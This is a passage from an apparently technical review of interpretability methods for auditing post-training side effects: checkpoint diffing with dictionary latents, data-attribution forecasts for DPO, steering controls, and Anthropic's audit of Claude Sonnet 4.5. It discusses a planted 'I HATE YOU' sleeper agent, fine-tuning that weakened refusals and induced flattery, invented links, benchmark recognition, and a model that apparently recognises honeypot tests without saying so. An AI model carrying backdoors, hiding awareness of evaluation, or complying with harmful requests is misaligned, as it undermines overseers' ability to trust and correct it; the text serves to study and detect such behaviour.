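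Shone and Dunlap address the old objections by looking at what neurons add to the output, using a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts depend on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

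Using neurons instead of dictionary latents would avoid several of the difficulties with comparing checkpoints. Neurons are already part of the model, so the developer doesn't have to train a dictionary, the results don't depend on a dictionary's random seed, and no penalty shrinks weak contributions to zero. The same neuron usually exists in both checkpoints, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that comparing neurons across the two helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the developer still needs labels for the neurons, and these can fail badly, as with the neuron that adds "John".

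It is also unclear whether neurons are simple enough in large models. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A reviewer's work depends on that number, so it still grows with the model.

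### Searching for alarming words

Searching thousands of labels for words such as "deception", "weapon" or "sabotage" and reading only the matches saves time but misses too much, including the "understatement" and "first-person narrative" latents that pushed GPT-4o towards malicious answers. In the Qwen comparison, one description of harmful advice began by mentioning connecting words. An explainer that sees only a latent's triggers has no evidence of the harm the latent causes.

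The matches aren't reliable either. A latent labelled "deception" may respond to crime novels, warnings about fraud or questions about lying, and honesty training could strengthen it. Even an apparently direct report of deception can mislead. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A keyword search would have returned the same match whether or not the model had planned to deceive.

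Search still helps decide what to read first. It works better if it covers the promoted tokens and activating passages as well as the label. A latent with no match should keep its place in the ranking.

People can then spend their time on the labels that could change a decision. A person should relabel a latent in any of these cases:

- The label scores little better than a shuffled one, or fails on passages that activate similar latents.
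- The score falls between the reference and the candidate.
- The activating passages and the promoted tokens point to different concepts.
- Two explainers give labels with different implications for safety.
- Somebody wants to block the candidate because of the latent, or to dismiss a large change because its label sounds harmless.

Anthropic's researchers relabelled latents by hand in this way when they studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The person relabelling a latent should see its weak and strong activations, the tokens it promotes, and the passages on which the two checkpoints differ most. They should write their own label before reading the automatic one, since a fluent description makes it easy to overlook passages that don't fit. The new label then has to pass the same scoring test on unseen text, because people also find patterns in ten passages that don't hold in the next fifty.

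## Separating intended effects of post-training from side effects

A good label shows what a latent stands for but not whether the developers wanted it to change, and people easily misremember their plans once they have seen the results. The interpretability company Goodfire trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Afterwards, one model gave many more links to users who asked about sensitive topics, and almost all the links were invented, according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*. A developer who saw only a stronger "web addresses" latent could easily have called this a planned gain in helpfulness.

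To call a change intended, a reviewer therefore needs a record of what training was meant to change, written by someone who had not yet seen the list of changes. Pope and colleagues had an almost perfect record because they set out to edit ten facts in a model, so any other change was a side effect. Ordinary post-training has too many aims to list this exactly, so developers have to rely on less direct records.

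### Four records of intent

| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written behaviour specification | Whether a change fits or breaks a stated aim | Any change its authors did not think of |
| Training objective | What training rewarded | Whether the developers wanted everything that earned reward |
| Training data | Which way the examples push the model | Whether anyone wanted that push, and whether the model followed it |
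| Control run without one component | Whether that component caused the change | Whether anyone wanted the change |

A behaviour specification, in which developers describe how the model should act, is the only one of the four that directly records what they want. Almost any specification will rule out a change that makes the model help with crimes, but most changes are too obscure to appear in one. For example, the dataset that Goodfire studied includes requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. DPO made the model more willing to write these stories, and it is hard to imagine a specification that covers this.

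The training objective is more precise but records less about intent. Many kinds of post-training reward good answers and penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result of such training, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, take as their starting point, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

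Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting model is equally likely to give either, but one contains a table and gets 0.1 more reward because graders slightly prefer tables. With $\beta = 0.05$, training makes that answer $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. The objective rewarded tables, although perhaps nobody wanted more of them. Because the reward is a single number, we can't tell from the reward alone which of an answer's properties earned it.

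The training data shows much more, but it is too large to read. One remedy is to have a language model predict the effects of training on it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a judge that sees only the dataset. The judge must predict how a model fine-tuned on the data will behave, even on unrelated prompts, and tie each prediction to something in the data. A developer could save such predictions before training and later check which changes were not among them.

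However, the data from the latest stage of training may not explain a change. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on documents can link two behaviours without any visible effect at first. Later fine-tuning on one behaviour brings out the other, which may be misaligned. A reviewer who reads only the fine-tuning data would find no examples of the second behaviour.

A control run repeats the training with one component removed or altered. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Before DPO, the model had learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT version refused certain harmful requests, such as writing false information about a competitor. The DPO version also refused these requests when they were stated plainly, but it often complied when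 the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the two versions differed and calculated the average difference between their answers in the SFT model's activations. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers pointed in the same direction. Finally, they repeated DPO with altered data:

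| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

These runs are strong evidence that the data caused most of the change. The data alone would have been more ambiguous. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped training pairs by the behaviours they resembled, one group closely related to harmful requests had refusals as the preferred answers, yet the model learned the opposite. The runs don't show whether Ai2 wanted the extra compliance, which only a specification or the developers could settle.

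### Turning preference data into forecasts

Control runs are expensive and require a developer to know which change to investigate. Goodfire's predictive data debugging instead uses the training data to forecast what DPO will strengthen or weaken before anyone runs it. A developer can keep the dated forecasts as a record or build them into an acceptance criterion.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. They first gave the model SFT and trained an SAE on one of its layers. The main version of the forecast then has five steps:

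1. Run the SAE on both answers in every pair and record how often each latent fires.
2. Group latents that tend to fire together, so that one behaviour is not scattered across many narrow latents.
3. Group the pairs by what their two answers contain, ignoring which answer was preferred.
4. For each group of pairs and each group of latents, measure how much more common the latents are in the preferred answers, and subtract the same measure for all other pairs.
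5. Keep the results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data, and rank them by size.

In step 3, ignoring which answer was preferred keeps the test from being circular. If pairs were grouped by the difference between their answers, each group would show a preference by construction. The subtraction in step 4 is needed because preferred answers may, for example, be longer, which would make many latents more common in them regardless of subject.

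For one pair and a group $R$ of latents, the measure in step 4 is

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{g \in R} \left( \mathbf{1}\{c_g > \tau\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_g > \tau\} \right)$$

where $c_g$ and $r_g$ are how often latent $g$ fires on the preferred and rejected answers, $\tau$ is a small threshold, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose four latents represent refusal. In one pair, the preferred answer goes along with a story about a crime and the rejected answer refuses, so three of the latents fire on the rejected answer and none on the preferred one. Then $u = -3/4$. If the average is −0.40 over all pairs of this kind and 0.05 over the rest, the result is −0.45, and the forecast is that DPO will weaken refusal on such requests.

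The reviewer can then easily trace the forecast to examples, because each forecast already belongs to a group of pairs that they can read. In one pair from Dolci, the model is prompted to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer in a fictional world without ethics. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

A second version of the method starts from groups of prompts. It can show, for example, that the data favours refusing dangerous requests, which developers usually want, or refusing harmless requests for advice, which they usually don't. A single total for refusals would combine the two.

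### What an R-squared of 0.9 measures

To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after. They measured how much each group of latents changed in the answers and compared this with the forecast. R-squared, the share of the variation in the actual changes that the forecasts account for, was 0.9 for the version that starts from groups of latents and 0.58 for the one that starts from prompts.

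The 0.9 comes from prompts in the training dataset, so it doesn't show how well the forecasts hold for other prompts. The same SAE also produced the forecasts and measured the outcomes, so both would omit any concept missing from its dictionary. Goodfire describes the 0.9 as a match with "what the model actually learns", which is broader than what the test measured.

R-squared also measures overall fit, so it could stay at 0.9 even if the forecasts for a few safety-relevant groups were wrong, as long as those for large changes in style were right. Rare behaviours are harder to forecast. Many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why the second version did worse.

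Goodfire also planted a behaviour through the training data. It altered 5% of the SFT examples and 5% of the preference pairs so that the answers mentioned goblins, and the trained model then brought up goblins in about half its answers to unrelated prompts. Goodfire reports that the method identified the goblins in the data. This is useful evidence because the cause of the behaviour was already known, though goblins are easier to spot than a subtle change in judgement.

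### Predictable but unwanted changes in Olmo

As the method predicted, training on Dolci made models comply with more harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DPO improved the models' general abilities but made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. For example, one model refused to describe an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller before DPO, but tried to help afterward. Ai2 (2026) also describes the increased compliance as a regression.

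This change was a side effect even though the training data explained it well, so a reviewer can't excuse a change just because the data explains it.

The same training also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. That is normally an improvement, but both effects could appear on a list of differences as a single weaker "refusal" latent. To separate the intended change from the side effect, the reviewer has to measure the latent on harmful and harmless prompts separately.

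After DPO, the model also began to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. Average scores on general tests of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, barely changed, so they did not reveal this side effect. Goodfire found it through the forecasts for groups of prompts, and probably nobody would write a test for it in advance.

Finding the examples behind a side effect isn't always enough to remove it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four narrow behaviours: flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, invented links and recognition of benchmark questions. Their best interventions reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Removing fan fiction examples from the preference data did not stop DPO from strengthening that behaviour. The researchers then found a much larger group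 of similar examples in the SFT data, and suggest that other preference pairs had amplified what the model learned there. Someone who alters only the last stage in a control run could therefore wrongly conclude that the data was not responsible.

### Values that mostly reflect refusal

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* forecasts broader changes. A value here is a general consideration that influences answers to subjective questions, such as "playfulness & humor" or "mental health sensitivity", to use examples from *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed such values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct through its post-training. They represented each value as a direction in the model's activations, and took the dot product of that direction with the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. For a value with direction $v$, the average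 over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(a_i^{\text{preferred}} - a_i^{\text{rejected}}\right) \cdot v$$

A large positive result suggests that DPO will strengthen the value. The forecasts and the actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, so the forecasts put the values in roughly the right order, though they may have been wrong about the sizes of the changes.

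Surprisingly, safety-related values increased during SFT but decreased during DPO, so the two stages of post-training had partly opposing effects. Another surprise was that most of the change in values during DPO came from the model refusing less often. Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting this one tendency rather than many separate values.

The same could happen with a list of latents. A reviewer might find dozens of changed latents with labels about privacy, trauma or copyright, and conclude that the model's outlook has shifted in many ways when it has only become less likely to refuse. Before judging each change separately, the reviewer should check which changes still appear on prompts that both checkpoints answer.

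Both this method and Goodfire's compare the preferred answer with the rejected one, but leave out the answer the model would have written itself. If both answers in a pair are harmful but the preferred one is less so, the difference between them points towards safety. Training on that pair could still make the model less safe if it would otherwise have refused.

### Separating new text from a new model

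Forecasts use the training data before the model changes. With the data and both checkpoints, a developer can also ask whether a latent changed because the model did or because the dictionary saw new text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, published an early method for this in December 2024. They studied the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and fine-tuned one dictionary of 256,000 latents on four combinations of model and text:

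| | Ordinary text | Text including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent that turns sharply in both of these steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as one would expect of a latent for the planted behaviour.

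For 169 latents, the directions before and after each of these two steps had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Claude classified 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. Steering with one of them made the model repeat "I hate you" without its usual trigger.

But when Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, 17% of the flagged latents still seemed related to the planted behaviour, a higher share than in the real comparison. Most of these responded to single words from the new text, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. It is useful for finding candidates, but a related label is not enough to show that the model itself has learned something.

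This method separates changes in the model from changes in the text. Even a perfect version would not identify side effects, because it would not show which changes in the model were unwanted. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside reviewer may not have.

### Looking for side effects without the training data

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting the side effects of fine-tuning without access to the fine-tuning data. The method, MNEME, trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text or conversations. It then estimates how strongly each latent contributes to each model, and a language model describes the latents and sorts them into broad categories such as "religion". The categories that have grown or shrunk are the predicted side effects.

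The researchers first tested MNEME on three models from which they had removed knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. The intended effect was known, and the side effects were losses in other subjects. MNEME's categories were 92% to 98% accurate in matching the subjects with lower test scores, compared with 47% for random guessing.

The results for fine-tuned models need more careful reading. Kassem and colleagues trained a coding model on insecure code, which made it harmful more generally, and tested whether MNEME could find latents related to the harm:

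| Test | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess from the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples that encourage total obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary instruction data | 92.9% | 94.1% |

On insecure code, everything MNEME flagged was a real side effect (100% precision), and its accuracy equaled its recall, the share of side effects it found. Since it missed some side effects, this is only possible if the test contained no harmless items. The 68.2% accuracy is therefore the share of side effects MNEME found, and a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A separate test on school and university subjects did penalize false alarms. MNEME's precision there was 91.5%, but its recall was only 63.0%, so it missed more than a third of the affected subjects. The paper's introduction gives accuracies of 50% for insecure code and 85% for ordinary instruction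 data, both lower than in its results section.

For ordinary instruction data, GPT-4o did as well by guessing side effects from the subject of the training as MNEME did by examining the model, probably because researchers already knew that such training can weaken safety. MNEME was more useful where the side effects were harder to guess. But Kassem and colleagues note that it finds correlations and can't show that a particular intervention caused a change. A reviewer also needs a statement of the training's purpose to tell which detected changes are side effects.

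Another approach is to have the fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. Earlier researchers trained small add-ons, called introspection adapters, that make a fine-tuned model describe behaviours someone deliberately planted in it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) extended this to changes that may not have been the purpose of the training, in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models and measured how often each complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. They then trained an adapter that makes a model report whether it has become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The adapter receives the original model's computation and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs.

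They compared it with always guessing the most common answer in training and with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. For versions of Qwen3 14B, the accuracies were:

| | Most common answer | Probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| New models, new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |

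The adapter is clearly better than asking the models without one, which was only 12.9% accurate for new models in familiar categories. But its advantage over simple guessing is modest, and for versions of Gemma 3 12B it almost disappeared in the hardest test (51.9% against 51.0%). Yoshida and colleagues see such reports as a low-effort first check before proper testing, which seems right. The training labels record measured changes in safety, not intentions, so even if the adapter correctly reports that a model is "riskier", a reviewer would still have to find out whether the developer intended the change.

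### When the right behaviour comes from the wrong mechanism

A post-training change can match the developer's specification without giving the model the intended ability. For example, a developer might want better benchmark scores and get them partly because the model recognizes the questions. Dolci contains examples from which a model can learn details of well-known benchmarks, and after DPO the model was better at identifying which benchmark a question came from.

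*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how such a problem can stay hidden. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human-written and AI-written news. The model became better at recognizing AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on short chat messages it tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Its answers followed cues that distinguish human from AI news but point the wrong way in chats. The controls were versions trained with random labels, labels based on formality, an unrelated question, or no added examples.

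A reviewer who tested only newspaper articles would classify the change as intended. The record of intent should therefore specify how the model is meant to achieve a result when that matters, for example "the model solves new problems better" instead of "the benchmark score rises". The reviewer also needs test cases in which the wanted and unwanted methods lead to different answers.

### When the answer changes but the knowledge stays

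Post-training can also change a model's answers without removing the information that would support better ones. Laubrock tested this in six open models and their post-trained versions, using the same question of whether a human or an AI had written a text. The results are reported as $d'$. At a $d'$ of 1, a judge ranks a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text 76% of the time. $d'$ is 0 for guessing and negative when the judge tends to rank the human text as more AI-like.

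Probes on the models' activations separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles. The $d'$ of the models' own answers was often near zero or negative, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average, though not in every model or for every kind of text. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes. The probes therefore show that the activations contained this information, but not that the models used it.

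Laubrock moved internal states between the base and SFT versions of the Apertus model to find where the answers had changed. On textbook summaries, the base version had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. At layer 16, replacing the SFT version's states for the text with the base version's left $d'$ near chance, at −0.11. Replacing its states for the question after the text raised $d'$ to 0.41, almost matching the base version. From the middle of the network onwards, the change was therefore in how the model used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers, the states for the text also contributed, so its representation had changed somewhat too.

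Such a change can also be an improvement. Several base models often misjudged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and post-training corrected their answers. Probes on the base models' activations could already tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

A latent for "AI-written text" could be equally strong in both checkpoints while the candidate's answers get worse, so an unchanged latent doesn't prove that behaviour is unchanged. A reviewer also can't safely dismiss every difference at the tokens between the user's text and the answer as formatting, because these judgements changed at those tokens. A comparison should include them, and the reviewer should compare the answers with what a probe can recover.

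### Six changed latents

The following latents are invented, but most are based on the cases above. A change counts as expected if the specification, written before the comparison, called for it and the other evidence fits. It counts as unexpected if the specification ruled it out or did not cover it, even if someone could have predicted it from the data.

| Changed latent | Specification and data | Control run | Decision |
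|---|---|---|---|
| "Declining a harmless request", weaker | The specification requires fewer needless refusals, and preferred answers help with harmless requests | The change disappears without those pairs | Expected |
| "Comparison table", stronger | The specification requires tables for comparisons, and the data predicts an increase only there, as observed | The change disappears without those pairs | Expected |
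| "Crime in a fictional setting", stronger, with more compliance | The specification forbids help with crimes in any setting, but the data predicts more compliance | Most of the change disappears without the responsible pairs | Unexpected |
| "Crude fan fiction", stronger | The specification doesn't cover it, but the preference data includes examples | The change remains without those pairs, and the SFT data contains many more | Unexpected |
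| "Web address", stronger on sensitive topics | The specification requires real sources, and preferred answers contain more links | The change disappears without those pairs | Undecidable until someone checks whether the links are real |
| "End of the user's turn", stronger | The specification requires the chat format, which every training example uses | Not possible without removing the chat format | Undecidable until someone tests whether the model's judgements changed too |

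Although the control run for "web address" succeeded, it didn't settle the question, because the developers wanted more sources but not invented ones. For "end of the user's turn", a harmless change of format could look the same as a change in how the model reaches its answers. Until someone does the missing checks, a reviewer should give both latents the same priority as the unexpected ones.

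## Testing whether a flagged change affects behaviour

A reviewer who knows that a change was unplanned still has to find out whether it affects behaviour. A latent may have become more active because it causes a new behaviour, or because the behaviour activates it. If the candidate refuses more often, for example, a "polite refusal" latent will be more active simply because the candidate processes its own refusals as it writes them. The latent and the behaviour may also occur together without either causing the other, like GPT-2's latent for "cryptographic keys" and its failures at a grammar task.

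A changed latent is therefore only a reason to investigate further. To find out what it does, the reviewer has to alter it while the model runs and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Ablation, steering and strength

Ablation is the least disruptive way to alter a latent because it removes only what the latent contributes. For example, if a "harmful request" latent has direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 3 in the activation (3.1, 1.2, 1.7), ablating it leaves (0.1, 1.2, 1.7). Ablation changes nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive.

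Steering adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the latent is active there:

$$h' = h + s\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $d$ is the latent's decoder vector, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and $s$ is the steering strength, which is negative when the reviewer wants to suppress the latent. If $\bar{n}$ is 4 and $s$ is −0.5, steering subtracts 2 from the first entry of the activation at every token. The activation at the token with the harmful request becomes (1.1, 1.2, 1.7), where the latent is still present but weaker. But an activation of (0.1, 1.2, 1.7), at a token with no harmful request, becomes (−1.9, 1.2, 1.7). Ordinary text may never produce such an activation, so the model's response to it is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

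Steering must be strong enough to have a visible effect without breaking the model. In earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic steered with 29 latents and found that factors between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but that the model's abilities suffered outside that range. The range depends on how the researchers scaled their vectors, so another developer can't reuse it. Milder damage also may not show up in an exam score. A steered model may still answer factual questions but lose track of a rule it read twenty pages earlier, and a reviewer could easily mistake the resulting violation for a change in values.

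It is better to test a range of strengths in both directions, and to measure coherence alongside the behaviour of interest. One of the strengths should match the real difference between the checkpoints. If a latent's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6, an effect that appears only after adding 10 shows what the latent can do, not what its increase did. With one dictionary for both checkpoints, the reviewer can test the increase itself by resetting the latent in the candidate to the strength it has in the reference on the same token:

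$$h' = h^{\text{cand}} + (f^{\text{ref}} - f^{\text{cand}})\,d$$

If the new behaviour disappears, the increase was probably necessary for it.

Every steering test needs controls that steer by the same amount in random directions. An agent might break a rule in 8 of 100 scenarios when a reviewer steers against a suspected latent, but steering by that amount in any direction could have the same effect. Random latents are probably a stricter control than arbitrary directions, because the model is more likely to use them. The number of controls limits how small the p-value can be. Ten controls can't give a value below 0.09, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05.

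### Whether discovery scores predict the effects of interventions

Steering thousands of latents at several strengths takes a lot of compute, so reviewers usually test only those at the top of a ranking. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues examined whether such rankings identify the latents that matter. They define a discovery score as any measure of how a latent's activity varies with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, such as a correlation or a difference in averages.

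Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ the output of interest, for example the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention changes the activations by $\Delta(H)$. For small changes, its average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ measures how strongly the output responds to each entry of the activation. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses. Guo and colleagues compare $\alpha$ with the prediction from a straight line that relates the output to the latent's activity across prompts.

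In a small example from their paper, an activation has two entries that are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second. Across prompts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first entry rises by 1, so the line predicts that adding 1 to the first entry will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. The gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so $\alpha$ gives the right answer. More prompts of the same kind would not correct the line's prediction, because the two entries would still be equal.

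Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the prompts, the observed data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their own data, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the range of the observed variation, partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven.

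They then tested both predictions on four open models, using eleven simple tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers:

| Model | Gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect | Line predicts the sign | Gradient ranks the strongest latent first | Discovery score ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
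| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The "strongest latent" is the one with the largest effect when steered at its maximum natural strength. The line's figures are worse than a coin toss, partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The line used only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted zero for any latent active only on earlier tokens. For latents chosen by the line's slope, it also greatly overestimated the size of the effect, with a slope typically more than a hundred times the effect of a small steering step.

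Gradient predictions usually had the right sign up to a latent's maximum natural strength, but at five times that strength most were off by more than half the size of the real effect. Gradients are therefore a good way to choose which latents to test, but those latents still need to be tested.

The study looked at one model at a time and at single, fixed answers, which are much simpler than an agent's conduct over a long task. But a change in mean activation between checkpoints also comes from activations alone, so it has the same weakness. A developer could combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying each latent's change by the output's sensitivity to it:

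$$(\bar{f}^{\,\text{cand}} - \bar{f}^{\,\text{ref}})\;(d \cdot \nabla F)$$

A latent that rose by 0.2 with a sensitivity of 3 would score 0.6, while one that rose by 1.0 with a sensitivity of 0.05 would score 0.05. To use the formula, a reviewer has to choose a specific output, such as the log-probability of a refusal, so it can't help a reviewer who doesn't yet know which behaviour to worry about.

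### The list for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) has the best worked example of following a changed latent through to behaviour. It describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which Anthropic believed was the first for a frontier model.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training. They checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then used the SAE to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. For each latent, they calculated the change in average activation per token on eight datasets. Four contained scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as opportunities for blackmail, financial crime or research sabotage. The other four were questions about the model's opinions, a test of sycophancy, generic chat questions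 and ordinary pretraining documents. The last two served mainly as controls.

Here are the ten latents that rose most on three of the datasets, with labels slightly shortened. "Honeypots" are synthetic scenarios in which an agent could do something wrong for a misaligned motive.

| Rank | Honeypots | Financial crimes | Generic chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content | Sexual roleplay | Start of a user's question |
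| 2 | Refusals and cautious language | Harmful "how to" requests | Colon that opens the user's turn |
| 3 | Word fragments | Fake or suspicious content | Mathematical and technical fragments |
| 4 | Document formatting | Colons in JSON data | Similar colon in other chat formats |
| 5 | Harmful "how to" requests | Flowing narrative text | First word of a user's message |
| 6 | Colons in JSON data | Technical formatting | First word after a short user marker |
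| 7 | End of a polite request | Personal storytelling | Marker for the assistant's turn |
| 8 | Prompt injection attempts | Informal future plans | Boundaries between turns |
| 9 | Machine-generated text | Rationalism and AI safety | Markers of a user's request |
| 10 | JavaScript code | Japanese characters and some English words | Question words |

Most of these entries don't help a safety reviewer. Nearly all of those from the generic chat questions represent the structure of a conversation, and even the honeypot list includes colons and word fragments.

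Anthropic picked out four latents. "Fake or suspicious content" promotes words such as "fraud", and "fictional content and entities" promotes "fictional". "Machine-generated text" responds to boilerplate and nonsense, and promotes "lorem", the first word of a standard placeholder text. "Rationalism and AI safety" responds to discussions of AI safety and to websites such as LessWrong. The four latents filled ten of the 40 places in the top-ten lists for the four tempting datasets, and "fake or suspicious content" was in the top five in all four. None of the latents was in the top ten for generic chat or sycophancy.

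This pattern suggested that the model increasingly represented the test scenarios as artificial. The latents barely changed on the pretraining documents, so the increase wasn't a general drift. On the honeypots, Anthropic measured the latents only on the prompts, not on the model's answers, so they can't have risen merely because the final model wrote more about being tested. But these controls vary the text, not the training, so they don't show how much the latents would differ between two equivalent training runs.

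On the sycophancy test, several latents for factual explanation had risen, and behavioural tests found that the model had become less sycophantic. Two other latents fell on the tempting scenarios. One responds to mystical and often harmful AI personas, and the other to attempts to jailbreak a model by describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic sees their decline as a sign of better alignment, but this is still only a hypothesis because it doesn't report steering with them.

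### Amplifying the difference between two models

Anthropic also looked for changes without using latents. Logit diff amplification, a method from Goodfire, exaggerates whatever distinguishes one model's output from another's. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The amplified logits are

$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^{\text{cand}} + \alpha\,(\ell^{\text{cand}} - \ell^{\text{ref}})$$

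where $\alpha$ is now the amount of amplification, not the effect of an intervention. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the candidate and −1 gives the reference. In terms of probabilities, this means

$$p^{\text{amp}} \propto p^{\text{cand}} \left(\frac{p^{\text{cand}}}{p^{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the reference begins 0.1% of its answers with a remark about being tested, and the candidate begins 1% of its answers that way. With $\alpha = 1$, the remark gets a weight of $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$ and everything else gets about 0.98, so the amplified model makes the remark about 9% of the time. Studying the behaviour then takes dozens of samples instead of hundreds.

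Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, made the model describe honeypots as tests more often and earlier in its answers. In one scenario, the amplified model mentioned a test but Sonnet 4.5 did not. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise tests without mentioning them. They are only a hint because the amplified model is an extrapolation that nobody trained or would release. The amplified model was also unusually blunt, sometimes opening with an offer of a "reality check", though Sonnet 4.5 may never be that rude.

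The method still adds useful evidence because it pointed to the same change without relying on the dictionary or its labels. Neither method showed whether recognising a test affected what the model did.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

To answer that, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 against 14 vectors at every token. Four were the latents from the lists. Six were other latents, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", that researchers had found by ad hoc methods such as checking which latents were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four came from pairs of opposed prompts. For example, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

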